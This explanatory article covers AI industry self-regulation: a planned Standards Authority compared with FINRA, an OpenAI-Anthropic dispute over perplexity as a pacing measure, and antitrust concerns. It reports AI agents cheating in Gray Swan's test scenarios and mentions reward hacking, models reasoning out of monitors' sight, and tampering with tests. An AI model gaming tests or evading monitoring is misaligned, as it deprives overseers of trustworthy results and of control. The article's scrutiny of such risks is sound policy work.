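TechCentral considers whether this body would have prevented the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June. Anthropic would have known the test in advance and could have fixed later flaws through an agreed process. But the US government could still have used its export-control powers even if the model had passed.

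### What FINRA has and the planned authority lacks

By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set up a standards authority without the government. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

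The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported the planned authority, citing people familiar with the plan who expected a launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Later claims that the authority has opened come from weak sources, so the safest assumption in early December is that it is still a plan.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
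|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Most US brokers, by law | Nobody at first, later every frontier developer in the US market | Nobody |
| Government oversight | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Federal | None |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, no access to the US market | Not set out |

A broker can't leave FINRA over a fine, because it would lose the right to deal with the American public. An AI company that disliked the authority's verdict could leave and release its model anyway. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it loses little when one leaves. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paid equal shares and one left, the authority would lose a third of its budget, so its testers might hesitate to fail a member's model.

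Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes a similar point in TechCentral about international bodies such as the Basel Committee. He thinks they worked because countries that ignored their rules faced real consequences, and says that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard".

The authority's relation to government testers is also unclear. The American institute already tests all three companies' models. It might accept the authority's results or repeat the tests. A private body could take over routine work, but it could hardly run the tests on nuclear weapons, which need restricted information. The government may become more involved. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Altman as saying that developers agreed under "White House Accords" to establish safety standards and best practices.

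### OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about a measure

On 4 December 2026, a group of AI leaders launched the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles had called in Scotland. The principles include human accountability and "prudence at the frontier", and IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) notes that they do not prescribe a regulatory system. The same day, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a long list of reservations about a measure OpenAI wanted companies to share.

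Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with a lower figure meaning better predictions. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually come next. The loss for each token is −log₂(p), where p is its probability, so the losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the average is 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss, so here it is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

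In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman and Brockman backed the idea on 30 November.

Perplexity has an advantage over the count of training operations that many laws use, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These models would apparently fall below the threshold in the California and New York laws, even though Anthropic is one of the leading developers.

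In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) thanks OpenAI for the data, publishes Anthropic's own, and offers to work on shared measures. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect what models learn in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, such as how to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan's figures for four older OpenAI models show how much this matters. The capability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of an index by the research group Epoch AI.

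| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. A limit at a capability score of 140 would instead have stopped o1 and o3 and allowed GPT-4.5.

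Companies could also get round a loss limit by ending pretraining just before they reach it and using the computing they save for more reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries about this because badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its reward instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's larger models have also done better on its automated misalignment tests, with Haiku 5.5 scoring 3.19 and the larger Fable 5.2 scoring 2.67 (lower is better). A limit on pretraining might therefore hold back the better-behaved models, though Kaplan concedes that the models' growing awareness of tests complicates the comparison.

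Companies could report perplexity honestly and still get figures that they can't compare. thezvi points out that perplexity depends on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same sentence with a total loss of 20 bits each, but one divides it into ten tokens and the other into eight. Their average losses per token are 2 and 2.5 bits, so their perplexities are 4 and 5.7. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference caused by tokenization. The companies would still have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data.

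The two companies are closer than the dispute suggests. OpenAI wants to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations", and its first limit would depend mainly on whether people can monitor the model. ITHome reports that Kaplan agrees with one reason for watching pretraining, that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it. Kaplan thinks more capable monitoring models could still catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with a test.

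Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks run after a model's training is complete, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan would also have outside auditors work inside each company and developers wait before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives figures for AI's share of the company's research and for the company's oversight of agents and use of computing power.

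The exchange shows how quickly self-regulation can work. Within weeks, two competitors published sensitive data that a government might have needed years and a new law to obtain. But they have not agreed on a common measure, which they would need before they could negotiate a limit.

### A uniform test without the companies' consent

Outsiders can run the same test on every company's models if the models are sold to the public. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat in the same 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

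The two Google models' results differ more than those of the best models from Google and OpenAI. Customers therefore learn little about how a particular model will behave from knowing that its developer has a safety framework or belongs to an industry body. Gray Swan did not have to negotiate the scenarios or scoring with anyone, so no developer could weaken them.

Like most countries' institutes, Gray Swan can test only the public product, but many of the most serious incidents of 2026 took place in test environments that the public could not see. Developers can also train their models for Gray Swan's scenarios. The members of an industry body could give Gray Swan early access, but they might also want a say in the test.

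### Is it a cartel?

On 13 September Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the largest American AI companies of forming a cartel in the name of safety. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* compares their plans with the American credit-rating system. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable ratings of bonds, so it gave official status to three rating firms, but did not publish how others could qualify. The companies that issued the bonds paid the firms to rate them. There were still only three firms 25 years later, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

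Gomez also describes how European carmakers won an exemption from competition law in 1985. They argued that cars were complex and dangerous, so manufacturers needed to control who sold and repaired them.

Hassabis's proposal addresses part of this criticism. The board would include representatives of open-source developers, smaller models would be exempt, and any company could qualify as a frontier developer by building a good enough model. These protections are much less certain in the Standards Authority, which three large companies are planning by themselves.

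The rating firms also competed for fees, so a bank could take its business to whichever firm was most generous. A developer could not do this if only one body tested models, even if the industry funded that body. But the Standards Authority plans to certify outside auditors, and if developers could choose among them, auditors would have a reason to be lenient to win business. The authority could prevent this by assigning an auditor to each model and paying the fee from a common fund.

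Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. He does not oppose common rules, and Cohere signed the Paris Declaration alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he wants the public and governments to find solutions in consultation with industry and coordinate them globally.

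### What competition law allows

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for both new regulation and an exemption from antitrust law. He spoke days after Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss slowing down. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that this was his personal opinion, and it was not a ruling on a standards body. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety.

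Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One thought a standards organisation could work under existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that keep competitors out.

The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that the society could not defend a restriction on competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to delay their models could face the same objection, even if their fears were sincere.

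Companies have little official guidance on which agreements with competitors are lawful. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary from aicentral, reports that the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The agencies took comments on a replacement until May 2026 but had not issued one when the commentary appeared. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, has asked the agencies to recognise that joint work on safety tests and standards often helps competition.

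Competition law makes it easier for companies to agree on how to test AI models than on how much risk to accept. Sharing a method for measuring a model's hacking ability is fairly easy to defend, because each company can still decide what to release and when. Agreeing on a score at which every company must withhold a model is much riskier, because it restricts what the companies sell. A government that wanted a common threshold could avoid much of this problem by setting the threshold itself.

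### Easy tests and absent developers

Companies that write their own test may choose one that they already pass. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had set a maximum cheating rate of 10% on Gray Swan's scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon would have passed, and xAI's Grok 4.7 would have failed. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash would also have failed, unless the companies had decided that it was not a frontier-class model. The limit might be sensible, but xAI would have good reason to question one that its competitors chose.

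Cautious companies also have a reason to want strict tests. OpenAI paused alone in September, and would have fallen less far behind its competitors if a common rule had made them pause too. A board with a majority of independent members and secret test questions would make it harder for member companies to write an easy test. The best evidence that the test was strict would be the body delaying a release by one of the companies that fund it.

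The absence of Chinese developers is harder to fix. Hassabis wants the rules to cover models from every country, but TechCentral points out that he does not explain how an American body would make companies such as DeepSeek or Zhipu submit their models. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that broad access makes AI more secure, and the company releases its models openly. If the United States eventually made the test compulsory, it could keep untested Chinese products off the American market, but it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

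A 30-day review of closed models would give software companies time to repair flaws before attackers could use them. But open-weight models are only months behind, so the review would not keep hacking abilities out of attackers' reach for long. Hassabis told Axios in July that within 18 months, open models could have today's hacking abilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats.

An industry body could test these models without their developers' cooperation. It could run its tests on a new Chinese model on the day of release and publish the scores next to those of its members' models. Chinese laboratories could then repeat the tests that did not depend on secret questions. The same tests would thus cover companies that had never agreed to them, though those companies could ignore the results.
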